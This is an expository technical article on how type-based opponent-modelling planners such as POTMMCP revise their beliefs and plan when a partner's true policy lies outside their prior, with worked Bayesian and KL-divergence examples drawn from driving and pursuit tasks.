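# Robustness of opponent-modelling planners to partners outside their policy prior

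## What does it mean for a partner to lie outside a planner's prior?

An opponent-modelling planner is a program that chooses its actions by predicting what the agents around it will do. It starts with a list of ways they might behave and a probability for each. It revises these probabilities as it observes the agents, and at every step it searches for the action with the best expected result. The name comes from chess and similar games, where much of the early work took place, according to Albrecht and Stone (2018) in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. The same methods work for teammates, so "partner" is a better word than "opponent" for the other agent, whether it cooperates, competes or does some of both.

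*POSGGym* (Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a library of test environments for such planners, explains the idea with two cars at an intersection. The planner drives one car and considers two possible drivers for the other: a "cautious" one, who slows down before entering, and an "aggressive" one, who tends to go through fast. If the other car barely slows, the planner assigns more probability to the aggressive driver and keeps a larger distance.

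A third kind of driver might brake early, as a cautious driver would, and then accelerate into the intersection anyway. When the planner detects the braking, it raises the probability that the driver is cautious and pulls out. Neither entry on its list describes this driver, and it cannot assign probability to a driver that isn't listed, so it can only shift probability between two wrong descriptions. This is the usual situation on real roads, because nobody can list every kind of driver in advance.

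### The game and its terms

The standard model for such encounters is the partially observable stochastic game. Several agents share a world whose state might include the positions, speeds and destinations of the cars. At each step all the agents act at once, and the state changes in a way that depends on their actions and partly on chance. Each agent then receives its own observation and reward. No agent can directly observe the state, or what the others saw and did.

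The game is a tuple ⟨I, S, S₀, A, O, T, Z, R⟩, where I is the set of agents, S the set of states, and S₀ a probability distribution over starting states. A and O are the sets of joint actions and joint observations, which have one component per agent. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a moves the game from state s to state s′, Z gives the probability of each joint observation after that transition, and R gives each agent's reward. The model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process when there is only one agent, and an ordinary stochastic game when all agents see the state. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) credits the model to 2004 work by Hansen and colleagues, and *SOM* (2026) uses it for opponent modelling by agents built on language models.

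An agent's history h is the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value in the POSGGym experiments, a reward fifty steps away is multiplied by about 0.6. A best response is the policy with the highest expected return against a given partner policy, or against a mixture of them. The best response might be to go when facing the cautious driver and to wait when facing the aggressive one. Against an even mixture of the two, it might be to edge forward and see what the other car does.

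The planner's list of policies is called its known policy set, and each policy on it is also called a type. The prior, written ρ, is the probability distribution the planner assigns to these policies before it observes anything. The posterior is that distribution after updating.

Schwartz and colleagues (2023) introduce a planner called POTMMCP and state the usual assumption that the partner follows a policy from a known, fixed set and that the planner knows the probability of each policy. They prove that, under this assumption and with unlimited search, POTMMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return when the partner's policy is drawn from that set with those probabilities. The theorem does not cover partners whose policies lie outside the set, and the paper leaves generalisation to such partners for future work.

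A partner lies outside the prior when its policy has prior probability zero, nearly always because nobody included it in the list of candidate policies. In the POSGGym study, Schwartz and colleagues give the planner one population of policies and then test it with partners from the same population (in-distribution) or a different one (out-of-distribution). The planner's model of the environment is exact throughout, so at the outset it can be wrong only about the partner.

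### One update, with numbers

For a set of policies π₁, π₂ and so on, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after history h:

Pr(πₘ | h) = ρ(πₘ) L(h | πₘ) / Σₖ ρ(πₖ) L(h | πₖ)

The likelihood L(h | πₘ) is the probability that policy πₘ would have produced the observed behaviour. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses a simpler setting, in which the planner sees every state and action. The standard likelihood there is a product with one factor for each of the partner's actions.

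Suppose that at each sighting a cautious driver slows with probability 0.9 and an aggressive driver with probability 0.2, and that the prior gives each type probability 0.5. The other car is then seen keeping its speed, which a cautious driver does with probability 0.1 and an aggressive one with probability 0.8. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.05 and 0.40, and dividing by their sum gives a posterior of 0.11 for cautious and 0.89 for aggressive. A second sighting at steady speed raises the posterior for aggressive to 0.985, close to certainty.

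The same rule can be applied to a driver who slows half the time, at random. Suppose that over four sightings the car slows, keeps its speed, slows and keeps its speed. The cautious driver would produce this sequence with probability 0.0081 and the aggressive one with probability 0.0256, which gives posteriors of 0.24 and 0.76. The real driver would produce it with probability 0.0625, about two and a half times the aggressive driver's figure. The posterior doesn't show this better fit because the rule makes the probabilities of the listed policies add up to one, and so only compares those policies with each other. With more sightings, the rule would assign nearly all the probability to the aggressive driver.

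Under partial observability, the partner's policy responds to the partner's own history, which the planner cannot see. The planner therefore needs a joint distribution over the world state, the partner's policy and the partner's history, starting from S₀(s)ρ(π). Exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, so practical planners approximate this distribution with sampled guesses, called particles, and choose actions by tree search. Because the distribution is joint, a mistake about the partner can also distort the planner's estimate of the world state.

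### Why the list is short, and who writes it

It is impractical for a planner to consider every policy its partner might follow, because there are too many. A partner with two actions that receives one of two signals at each of ten steps has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. If the partner can randomise, its possible policies are uncountable. In the POSGGym driving task, each car has five actions and about 6.6 million possible observations, but an episode lasts at most fifty steps, which is too little evidence to learn an arbitrary policy.

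A short list of types avoids this problem. Albrecht and Stone point out that if the true type, or one similar enough, is on the list, the posterior can often concentrate on it after only a few observations. Each type also specifies a complete behaviour, so the planner can predict what the partner would do in situations that have not yet come up. In the POTMMCP experiments, the lists held four or five policies, and one larger test used fifteen. The drawback is that the planner considers only a handful of the infinitely many possible policies.

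The simplest way to make the list is to write it by hand. POSGGym's driving task has five hand-written drivers, which all take the shortest route and differ only in how near another car must come before they stop. A0 stops if it sees a car anywhere and waits until that car is out of view, A100 never stops, and A40, A60 and A80 fall in between. Designers can also train policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Schwartz and colleagues trained six neural networks for the same driving task with a scheme based on self-play, in which a policy practises against itself. They then removed similar networks, leaving five. For a pursuit game, they also trained sequences of policies in which the first learns against random movement and each later one learns against the one before it. Other methods extract types from records of past interactions or generate them automatically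 from the problem description.

How far a partner lies outside the prior depends partly on where it came from. In the driving task, one population is entirely hand-written and the other entirely trained, while in the pursuit game both consist of networks trained by overlapping methods. The label "out-of-distribution" indicates which population a partner came from, not how far it is from the prior, so results from the two tasks may not mean the same thing.

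### From Harsanyi's types to ad hoc teamwork

The word "type" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. A player's choice then depends on what he expects the other's payoffs to be, on what he thinks the other expects about his own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that assigns each player a type, which fixes that player's payoffs and information. Each player learns only his own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, so they can treat the game as one with known rules in which the other players' types are hidden.

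Albrecht and colleagues, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, report that this last assumption was controversial at the time because it was disputed whether players could know the true distribution of types. The same assumption fails when a driver is missing from the list. Game theorists went on to ask whether players who learn in this way reach an equilibrium. Artificial intelligence researchers used the same framework for a narrower purpose, to get good results for one agent among strangers, and came to treat a type as a black-box program that takes in a history and returns action probabilities.

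Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged the field to build an agent that can cooperate with previously unknown teammates, a setting they called ad hoc teamwork. Their opening example is a group of passers-by who help an injured cyclist without a common language or any idea of who knows first aid. To evaluate such an agent, they proposed forming a competent team from a pool, replacing a random member with the candidate and comparing scores. The test assumes that the candidate knows the pool, although the pool may be infinite and defined by little more than a bound, such as a top speed of two metres per second. Elsewhere in the paper, they call for agents that can deal with whatever teammates turn up, without knowing in advance how they will behave. A planner that considers only a short list of partner policies can do well on the test and still fall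 short of this broader goal.

### Five kinds of partner

The simplest case is a partner whose policy is in the prior's set. Albrecht and colleagues extend a result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer to show that, if the partner keeps one type throughout and the prior gives every listed type some probability, the planner's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate. The planner can predict accurately without identifying the partner's type. In one example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner is one of two types that may turn hostile forever after the planner's first hostile move, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the two types were equally likely beforehand and the partner turns hostile at once, the posterior odds stay at five to one in favour of the second type. This does not affect the predictions, because both types behave identically from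 then on.

A partner may instead switch between policies in the set, so that each action fits some listed policy but no single one explains the whole sequence. In the example of the cautious and aggressive drivers above, ten sightings at steady speed put the odds at about a billion to one in favour of aggressive. If the driver then turns cautious, the car has to slow fourteen times in a row before the posterior favours cautious, because the rule treats the policy as fixed. People may well switch like this, and in an earlier experiment with human players Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for subjects who changed between several simple types.

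A partner can also lie outside the set but close to a member, such as a driver who slows with probability 0.85 when the listed one slows with probability 0.9. Albrecht and Stone cite work by Barrett and colleagues in a pursuit game, where a planner could perform well without knowing the true types as long as it knew sufficiently similar ones. It is harder to say what counts as similar. A driver who matches the cautious type in 99 situations out of 100 is close by any count of actions, but may still cause a crash by failing to yield in the other one.

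Some partners behave in ways to which every policy on the list assigns zero probability. Suppose the list holds only A40 and A80, and the driver is A60. As the cars approach each other, the driver passes the distance at which A40 would have stopped, so A40's likelihood falls to zero. A little later the driver stops where A80 would have carried on, so A80's likelihood also falls to zero. The posterior is then undefined, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. This can happen whenever the listed policies never randomise, even if the partner's behaviour lies between theirs, as it does here. Kalai and Lehrer's result excludes such cases by assuming absolute continuity, which requires the player's beliefs to give some probability to whatever can really happen.

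The last kind of partner adapts to the planner. Adaptation alone does not put it outside the set, since a policy may depend on the whole history and a listed type can itself be a learner, but designers mostly list policies that do not learn during the encounter. Stone and colleagues note that an agent whose teammate has a fixed strategy should simply learn that strategy and play the best response. They add that even this simplest case can become intricate if the teammate adapts, and that teammates may be modelling the agent while it models them. At the intersection, a driver who meets the same planner every morning may learn that it always gives way, and stop slowing down. The planner will classify this driver as aggressive and give way even more readily, although the planner's own caution produced the behaviour.

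## How does such a planner choose its actions?

A planner gives way at an intersection because it calculates that waiting has a higher expected return than going. The simplest version of this calculation is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and colleagues use as a general description of type-based planning. HBA assumes that the planner observes the state and every action. POTMMCP approximates the same calculation by sampling, and also works when states and actions are hidden from the planner.

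### The exact calculation

For a single partner, HBA gives each of the planner's actions a an expected payoff E(h, a) after history h:

E(h, a) = Σₘ Pr(πₘ | h) Σₓ πₘ(x | h) Q(h, a, x)

Q(h, a, x) = Σₛ′ T(s, ⟨a, x⟩, s′) [R(s, ⟨a, x⟩) + γ maxₐ′ E(h′, a′)]

In the first line, x is an action of the partner, Pr(πₘ | h) is the posterior probability of type m, and πₘ(x | h) is the probability that this type would now play x. The line averages Q over the partner's possible types and actions. Q, the value of the two actions together, is the planner's immediate reward R plus the discounted value of its best next action a′, averaged over the possible next states s′. The history h′ is h with the two actions and the new state added. Because the second line refers back to the first, the calculation expands into a tree of all possible futures, and HBA computes a new posterior at every point in the tree.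 HBA then takes the action with the highest E, breaking ties at random.

Suppose that getting through the intersection is worth 1, a crash −1 and staying put 0, and that the planner gets through only if the other car slows. As before, a cautious driver slows with probability 0.9 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. If the two types are equally likely, the car slows with probability 0.55, so going is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. After the planner sees the car hold a steady speed once, the posterior probability that the driver is aggressive is 0.89. The chance of slowing drops to 0.28 and going is worth about −0.44, so the planner waits.

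The recursion also accounts for the value of information, so HBA needs no separate rule for exploring. Suppose the planner can wait one step and then decide whether to go. If it sees the car slow, which has probability 0.55, its posterior for cautious rises to 0.82 and going is then worth about 0.55. If the car keeps its speed, the planner stays put and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30 before discounting, three times as much as going at once.

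Albrecht and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes the partner's true type is on the list. If a driver slows half the time at random, seeing what they do once doesn't help predict what they will do next, and going is worth 0 whatever the planner has seen. The planner would still calculate a value of 0.30 for looking first, entirely because its list is wrong.

The drawback of HBA is how much computation it needs. If the planner and its partner have five actions each, there are 25 joint actions at every step. Even if each joint action led to only one next state, looking ten steps ahead would mean evaluating 25¹⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion. With three partners, there would be 625 joint actions per step. Albrecht and colleagues therefore suggest cutting off the recursion at a fixed depth or, in complex problems, sampling futures at random. Partial observability increases the computation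 further.

### One simulation, step by step

POTMMCP extends Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), a single-agent planner that Silver and Veness introduced in 2010 in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a sampled next state, observation and reward. It grows a search tree in which each node is a history, and estimates a history's value as the average return of the simulations that pass through it. Silver and Veness applied it to a version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶ states.

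Schwartz and colleagues add a partner by making its policy and history part of the hidden state, so each particle in POTMMCP holds an environment state, a partner policy and a partner history. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, which POMCP can solve. Each simulated partner follows one listed policy for the whole simulation.

Before each real move, the planner runs as many simulations as time allows. It starts each one by drawing a particle at random from its current belief. The particle might specify that the other car is three squares away, that its driver is aggressive, and that the driver has not yet seen the planner's car. The planner treats these details as true throughout that simulation.

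The simulation moves down the tree from the current history, a stage called selection. At each node it samples the partner's action from the particle's policy, given the particle's partner history. For the planner's own action, it uses a rule called PUCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c [(1 − λ) P(a | h) + λ / |Aᵢ|] √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here Q(h, a) is the average return of the simulations that have tried action a at history h. N(h) is the number of visits to the node, N(h, a) is the number of times the simulations chose a there, and |Aᵢ| is the number of actions the planner has. P(a | h) is the probability that the search policy gives to a. The constant c sets the weight on exploration, and λ mixes in some uniform probability so that the search eventually tries even actions the search policy would never take. The 2023 experiments used c = 1.25 and λ = 0.5.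 The POSGGym experiments used the same c but lowered λ to 0.25.

Suppose a node has 100 visits, 80 for going and 20 for waiting. Their average returns are 0.60 and 0.55, and the search policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the 2023 constants, the second term is 0.11 for going and 0.18 for waiting. The totals are 0.71 and 0.73, so the next simulation tries waiting, although going has the better average so far. As visits increase, the second term shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on the average returns.

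After both agents act, the simulator returns the next state, the rewards and an observation for each agent. The simulation adds the partner's action and observation to the partner's history, so a simulated driver reacts to what that driver would have seen, which may differ from what the planner sees.

When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds a node for it, a step called expansion. The planner then estimates the return from that point on. Policies trained by reinforcement learning usually come with a value function, which predicts this return directly. If there is no value function, as with hand-written policies, the planner plays the simulation out to the end, which is called a rollout and takes longer.

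In the last stage, backup, the simulation passes this estimate back up the tree, adding the discounted rewards on the way and updating the counts, the averages and P(a | h). Earlier planners that used PUCT set P only once, when they created a node, because they could treat each node as a known state. In POTMMCP, a new node is based on a single particle, which may contain the wrong partner. POTMMCP therefore averages P over all the particles that pass through the node, and P comes to reflect the belief at that history.

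When search time runs out, the planner takes the action that its simulations tried most often and receives a real observation. It keeps the part of the tree that matches this action and observation and discards the rest. The particles stored at the matching node form the new belief, and the planner adds more by rejection sampling. It draws a particle from the previous belief, simulates the action it took, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation equals the real one.

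This filtering applies Bayes' rule without calculating a likelihood. Suppose the belief holds 1,000 particles, half with a cautious driver and half with an aggressive one, and the planner sees the other car keep its speed. On average, 50 of the cautious particles and 400 of the aggressive ones will match this observation. That leaves 11 per cent cautious and 89 per cent aggressive, the same posterior as the exact formula. Silver and Veness warn that a planner can run short of particles late in an episode, and they suggest adding noise to the existing ones. If the noise changes only the environment state, for example by moving a simulated car one square, every particle still has a policy from the list.

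### Where the search policy comes from

PUCT saves time only if P favours good actions. The usual way to get a search policy is to train a new one, which is slow and must be repeated when the list of partners changes. Schwartz and colleagues instead reuse policies that the planner already has. In a symmetric game like the driving task, where both sides have the same role, any policy that describes the partner can also control the planner's own car.

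They first play every available policy against every listed partner, for 1,000 simulated episodes per pairing, and record the average returns in a payoff table. A rule called the meta-policy then turns the table into probabilities. If U(πᵢ, πₘ) is the planner's average return from using policy πᵢ against partner πₘ, the meta-policy chooses πᵢ with probability

σ(πᵢ | πₘ) = exp[U(πᵢ, πₘ) / τ] / Σₖ exp[U(πₖ, πₘ) / τ]

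This function is called a softmax, and τ is its temperature. Suppose a bold policy earns 1.0 against a cautious driver and a patient one earns 0.5. At τ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, the two exponentials are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the meta-policy gives the bold policy a weight of about 0.88 and the patient one about 0.12. A temperature near zero would put nearly all the weight on the bold policy, and a very high one would split it almost evenly.

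The planner does not always pick the best entry in the payoff table because the entries are average returns from the start of an episode. Halfway through, when the planner's belief has changed and the cars have moved, another policy may be better, so the softmax keeps some weight on the alternatives. How much weight they get depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, the same temperature would give the patient policy almost no weight. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the temperature, and they leave open whether its best value can be calculated from the payoff table.

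During search, the planner draws a policy from the meta-policy for each particle, based on the partner in that particle, so the search policy changes with the belief. For example, if the payoffs are reversed against an aggressive driver, and the belief is 0.11 cautious and 0.89 aggressive, the bold policy gets a total weight of about 0.20 and the patient one 0.80.

In these environments, one simulated episode takes less than a second, and adding a partner to the list requires computing only the payoffs that involve it. But the list now determines which of the planner's own actions the search tries first, as well as supplying the predictions of what the partner will do. In the POSGGym study, Schwartz and colleagues also tested a version called Combined, which replaces the meta-policy with a network trained as a best response to the whole list.

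### What the convergence theorem guarantees

POTMMCP's search computes a value for the planner's current history. A theorem shows that, as the number of simulations N grows, this value converges in probability to within ε / (1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, and that its bias shrinks at the rate of log N / N. A simulation stops once the discount γᵗ falls below ε. The theorem requires a suitable exploration constant c and a positive probability for every action, which any λ above zero ensures.

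The experiments used ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the permitted error is 1, equal to the reward for reaching the destination in the driving task. In practice the cutoff made no difference, because the discount takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01 and no episode lasted longer than 100 steps.

The usual assumption that the partner's policy comes from a known set of policies with a known prior matters much more. The proof converts the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, shows that POTMMCP's simulations produce the same distribution of histories as that process, and then applies Silver and Veness's convergence analysis. Their result holds if the planner's belief is correct. Given enough particles, POTMMCP's belief is correct only under this assumption about the partner.

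If the partner's policy is outside the prior, the search still converges, but to the best plan against the policies in the prior, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Running more simulations reduces the error from too little search, but it cannot add the missing policy.

### The 2023 experiments

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP in the driving task, in a pursuit game where an evader tries to reach a safe place unseen, and in a predator-prey game where two or four predators must cooperate to catch prey. The four-predator version has on the order of 10¹⁴ states. The planner had 0.1 to 20 seconds to search before each move, and its partners were neural-network policies from sets of four or five.

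In the driving and pursuit tasks, conditions favoured the planner because it already had a policy trained against each partner it might meet. The policies came from a sequence of five networks, each trained to respond to the one before it. The partner used one of the first four, while the meta-policy could draw on all five.

Schwartz and colleagues mainly compared POTMMCP with I-POMCP-PF, which they adapted from the planner in *Decision-theoretic planning with communication in open multiagent systems* (2022) by removing its communication model and allowing a belief over several types. With equal search time, POTMMCP earned higher returns in every environment. In two environments, it also matched a baseline that was given the partner's policy in advance and used the best response available in the set.

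Much of the gain came from looking further ahead. At 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP searched to a depth of about 13 steps, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. The extra depth especially helped the evader, whose early choice between paths affects its chance of reaching safety much later. Episodes can last 100 steps, so the planner still relied on the value function for most of the future.

Schwartz and colleagues found that I-POMCP-PF performed worse when the meta-policy's value function alone replaced its random rollouts. Their explanation is that the predicted values of two actions often differ by so little that random variation between simulations hides the difference. PUCT favours the actions that the search policy prefers, so it can act on small differences. However, they note that a bad search policy introduces a bias that takes extra search time to overcome.

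They also replaced the meta-policy with each single policy in turn. The best of these did about as well as the meta-policy, but the worst usually did much worse, and there was no obvious way to tell beforehand which policies would do well. Of the temperatures, 0.25 had the highest average return, but it was not significantly better than greedy or uniform choice. The evidence is therefore stronger for mixing several policies than for this way of weighting them.

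As the theory predicts, in all the environments the planner assigned more probability to a known partner's true policy as the episode went on, and it predicted the partner's actions more accurately. More search time generally improved both the beliefs and the predictions, partly because it increased the number of particles. Accuracy fell late in unusually long episodes, after about 37 steps in the two-predator game, probably because the agents had reached situations that rarely occur.

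In larger tests on the driving and pursuit tasks, with fifteen policies, POTMMCP still improved with search time and did significantly better than the meta-policy without search. A longer list doesn't slow down a simulation, because each simulation uses a single particle, but it leaves fewer particles for each policy. At 100 particles per second of search, a planner with 0.1 seconds per move has about ten particles. At least four of the fifteen policies would then have none, and for the rest of the episode the planner would treat a partner using one of them as if that policy were not on the list.

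All these results concern partners from the known set. An appendix reports a first test with other partners, in which returns were significantly lower.

### Three other models of the partner

The POSGGym study compares POTMMCP with three planners that also use tree search and particles. These planners make different assumptions about the partner or search without a ready-made policy.

POMCP was designed for one agent, so Schwartz and colleagues treat the partner as part of the environment and let it act uniformly at random. A driver with five possible actions takes each with probability 0.2, whatever the situation. The planner learns nothing about the driver's habits, because it has no alternatives to compare. On the other hand, it never rules out an action that the partner might really take. To choose its own actions in the tree, POMCP uses a rule called UCB, which picks the highest value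 of

Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

This has the same purpose as PUCT but contains no search policy, so at a new node every action starts out equal.

IPOMCP comes from *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020), which generalised Monte Carlo tree search to problems with many agents, such as fighting wildfires, where agents may come and go. The planner modelled a few neighbours and extrapolated from them to the rest. According to OASYS, a research project on open multi-agent systems, a 2022 extension used nested tree search to estimate the neighbours' plans during the interaction instead of needing them in advance. For the POSGGym study, Schwartz and colleagues gave IPOMCP the known policy set instead. It therefore has the same kind of belief about the partner as POTMMCP, but it searches with UCB and random rollouts. Since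 both planners consider the same partners, a difference in their returns comes mainly from how they search.

INTMCP assumes, instead of using a list, that the partner is also a planner, one that reasons about the other agent to a lower level. At level 2, the setting in the POSGGym study, the planner models a level-1 partner, which in turn models a level-0 agent. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes how INTMCP keeps a linked search tree for each level and concentrates on the situations that matter for the planner's current belief. INTMCP found substantially better policies than an earlier solver, in some cases more than 50 times faster. However, it divides its simulations among several trees, so each tree gets fewer of them.

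| Planner | Assumed partner | Rule for choosing actions in the tree | Value of a new node |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | Acts at random | UCB | Random rollout |
| IPOMCP | Follows a policy from the known set | UCB | Rollout with random actions for the planner and the sampled policy for the partner |
| INTMCP | Plans at the next lower level of reasoning | UCB | Random rollout |
| POTMMCP | Follows a policy from the known set | PUCT with the meta-policy | Value function, or a rollout with the meta-policy |

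A planner that does without a list can still have a wrong prior. Schwartz notes that INTMCP depends on the partner using a specific level of nested reasoning. In the POSGGym study, no partner acted at random or used explicit recursive reasoning, so POMCP and INTMCP had the wrong model of every partner.

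## What happens to the beliefs when the true policy is not in the set?

If none of the listed policies fits a partner, one might expect the planner to stay undecided between them. In general it does not. Berk proved in 1966 that, when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to that distribution, even if the closest one is far off. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains. For a partner who takes action x with true probability p(x), and a listed policy that gives it probability π(x), the divergence is

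D(p ‖ π) = Σₓ p(x) ln [p(x) / π(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the partner's true policy and a listed policy is how much higher the log probability of the partner's action is, on average, under the true policy than under the listed one. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and large when the listed policy gives low probability to actions the partner often takes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

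### Why the closest policy wins

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, show how the divergence comes out of Bayes' rule when there are two hypotheses. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per observation, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [Pr(π₁ | h) / Pr(π₂ | h)] = ln [ρ(π₁) / ρ(π₂)] + Σₜ ln [π₁(xₜ) / π₂(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the partner's action at observation t. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms in the last sum approaches their expected value under the partner's true probabilities, which is

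Σₓ p(x) ln [π₁(x) / π₂(x)] = D(p ‖ π₂) − D(p ‖ π₁)

The two sides are equal because ln(π₁/π₂) = ln(p/π₂) − ln(p/π₁). On average, each observation therefore adds this difference to the log odds of π₁ over π₂. If π₁ is closer to the true policy, its odds grow exponentially and the probability of π₂ goes to zero. The prior odds enter only once, so a prior that favours π₂ delays this outcome but doesn't change it.

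The relative weight the planner gives two wrong policies depends on the difference between their divergences from the true policy, however large both divergences are. Suppose a partner yields at an intersection with probability 0.7, and the planner considers only two policies, one that yields with probability 0.01 and one with probability 0.001. Their divergences are 2.62 and 4.22 nats, so both fit very badly. But the log odds shift towards the first policy by an average of 1.61 per observation, and on average three observations are enough to give it about 99 per cent of the posterior, so a planner can become nearly certain of a policy that is wrong about most of what the partner does.

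When a partner's behaviour varies with the situation, the divergence is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose a driver yields with probability 0.9 by day and 0.2 after dark, and one encounter in a hundred happens after dark. A policy in the set that yields with probability 0.9 day and night has a divergence of 0.014. Another that yields with probability 0.8 by day and 0.2 after dark has a divergence of 0.036, because it is slightly wrong by day, when most encounters happen. The posterior therefore moves to the first policy, even though that policy greatly overestimates how often the driver yields after dark.

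### An example in numbers

Let the partner yield with probability 0.7 at every encounter, whatever happened before. The planner's two types yield with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, and its prior gives each of them one half. Going pays 1 if the partner yields and −5 if not, and waiting pays 0. The planner sees whether the partner yields whichever action it takes itself, so its choices have no effect on its evidence. The divergences are

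D(0.7 ‖ 0.9) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154

D(0.7 ‖ 0.4) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.184

The 0.9 type is closer, and the log odds drift towards it by 0.030 nats per observation.

If the planner predicts that the partner will yield with probability q, it values going at q − 5(1 − q), or 6q − 5, which is positive only when q is above 5/6. At the start it predicts 0.65 and values going at −1.1, so it waits. This is the right choice because the true value of going is −0.8. The planner switches to going once the posterior probability of the 0.9 type exceeds 0.867, which means odds of 6.5 to 1, or log odds of 1.87. The log odds rise by an average of 0.030 per observation, so the switch takes about 62 observations on average. In the long run, the planner predicts a gain of 0.4 per encounter but loses 0.8 on average.

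The planner's prediction was more accurate before it had observed anything. The prior prediction of 0.65 is 0.05 away from the true value of 0.7, while the final prediction of 0.9 is 0.2 away. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two types, the planner would predict exactly 0.7. The posterior doesn't stay at those weights because Bayes' rule assumes that a single type produced the whole sequence. Adding a third type that yields with probability 0.7 would fix this example, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

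The figure of 62 describes the average path, and single runs vary widely around it. The log odds rise by 0.81 each time the partner yields and fall by 1.79 each time it doesn't. Both steps are much larger than the average drift of 0.03. Three yields in a row at the start, which have a probability of 0.34, are enough to make the planner go. After fifty observations, the number of steps in the longest POSGGym driving episode, about 45 per cent of planners would choose to go. The share rises to 77 per cent after 1,000 observations and 95 per cent after about 4,400. Berk's theorem gives the direction of the drift, but when two types fit about equally badly, the planner's beliefs within an episode depend on chance.

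The result also depends on whether the partner yields with probability above or below 0.688, where the two divergences are equal. A partner at 0.67 is numerically closer to 0.9 than to 0.4, but the posterior drifts to the 0.4 type. This error is harmless because the planner keeps waiting, which is the correct action. A partner just above 0.688 behaves almost identically, but the posterior drifts to the 0.9 type and the error is harmful.

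### When every type rules out what happened

The divergence is infinite if a type assigns probability zero to something the partner sometimes does. Observing that action once eliminates the type permanently, however well it predicted everything else. If the 0.9 type in the example were replaced with a type that always yields, the first time the partner failed to yield, all of the posterior probability would move to the 0.4 type and stay there.

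If every type has an infinite divergence, there is no closest one for the posterior to settle on. This happened with the driver A60 above, when the posterior became undefined. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such cases by assuming that at least one hypothesis gives positive probability to every observation that can occur. They show that without this assumption, the equilibrium they define may not exist.

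A particle-based planner has the same problem when it filters its particles. If no listed policy can produce the real observation, the planner discards every particle and could sample forever without finding one to keep. Bayes' rule does not determine what the planner should believe next, so the programmer has to choose a fallback, such as returning to the prior.

If the listed policies randomise a little, they avoid the division by zero, but the beliefs may still be useless. Suppose one type plays action A with probability 0.99 and the other plays B with probability 0.99, while the partner tosses a fair coin. The two divergences are equal, so the log odds have no drift, but each observation moves them up or down by 4.6. The posterior therefore keeps swinging between near certainty that the partner will play A and near certainty that it will play B.

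### Partners who switch between types

The standard update can fail even if every policy the partner uses is on the list. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. The partner's type is drawn at random before each move, with equal probability. Once the partner has played both actions, both types have a likelihood of zero, and the posterior is undefined from then on.

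They call the standard update the product posterior, because it multiplies the probabilities that a type gave to the partner's actions. Their alternative, the sum posterior, adds them up:

L(h | πₘ) = Σₜ πₘ(xₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the history before action xₜ. A single zero now adds nothing to a type's score, and no longer wipes it out. In the example, the A type gains one point whenever the partner plays A, and the B type whenever it plays B. Their shares approach one half each, which is correct.

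The sum posterior has a different weakness. In another of their examples, the partner always plays A, and the list contains this type and one that plays A or B with equal probability. The true type gains 1 point per observation and the other gains 0.5, so the posterior settles at 2/3 and 1/3. The planner therefore keeps assigning B a probability of 1/6, although the partner never plays it. The product posterior would have converged quickly to the true type.

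Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior learns the correct distribution if the average overlap and the average stochasticity both go to zero. Overlap measures how far different types give probability to the same observed actions, and stochasticity measures how random the types are. In the example with the types "always A" and "A or B", the average overlap is 0.75 and the average stochasticity is 0.5. The condition is demanding because it requires types that hardly randomise and hardly ever agree. For several partners whose switches are linked, *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) proposes a further update that can learn the correlation.

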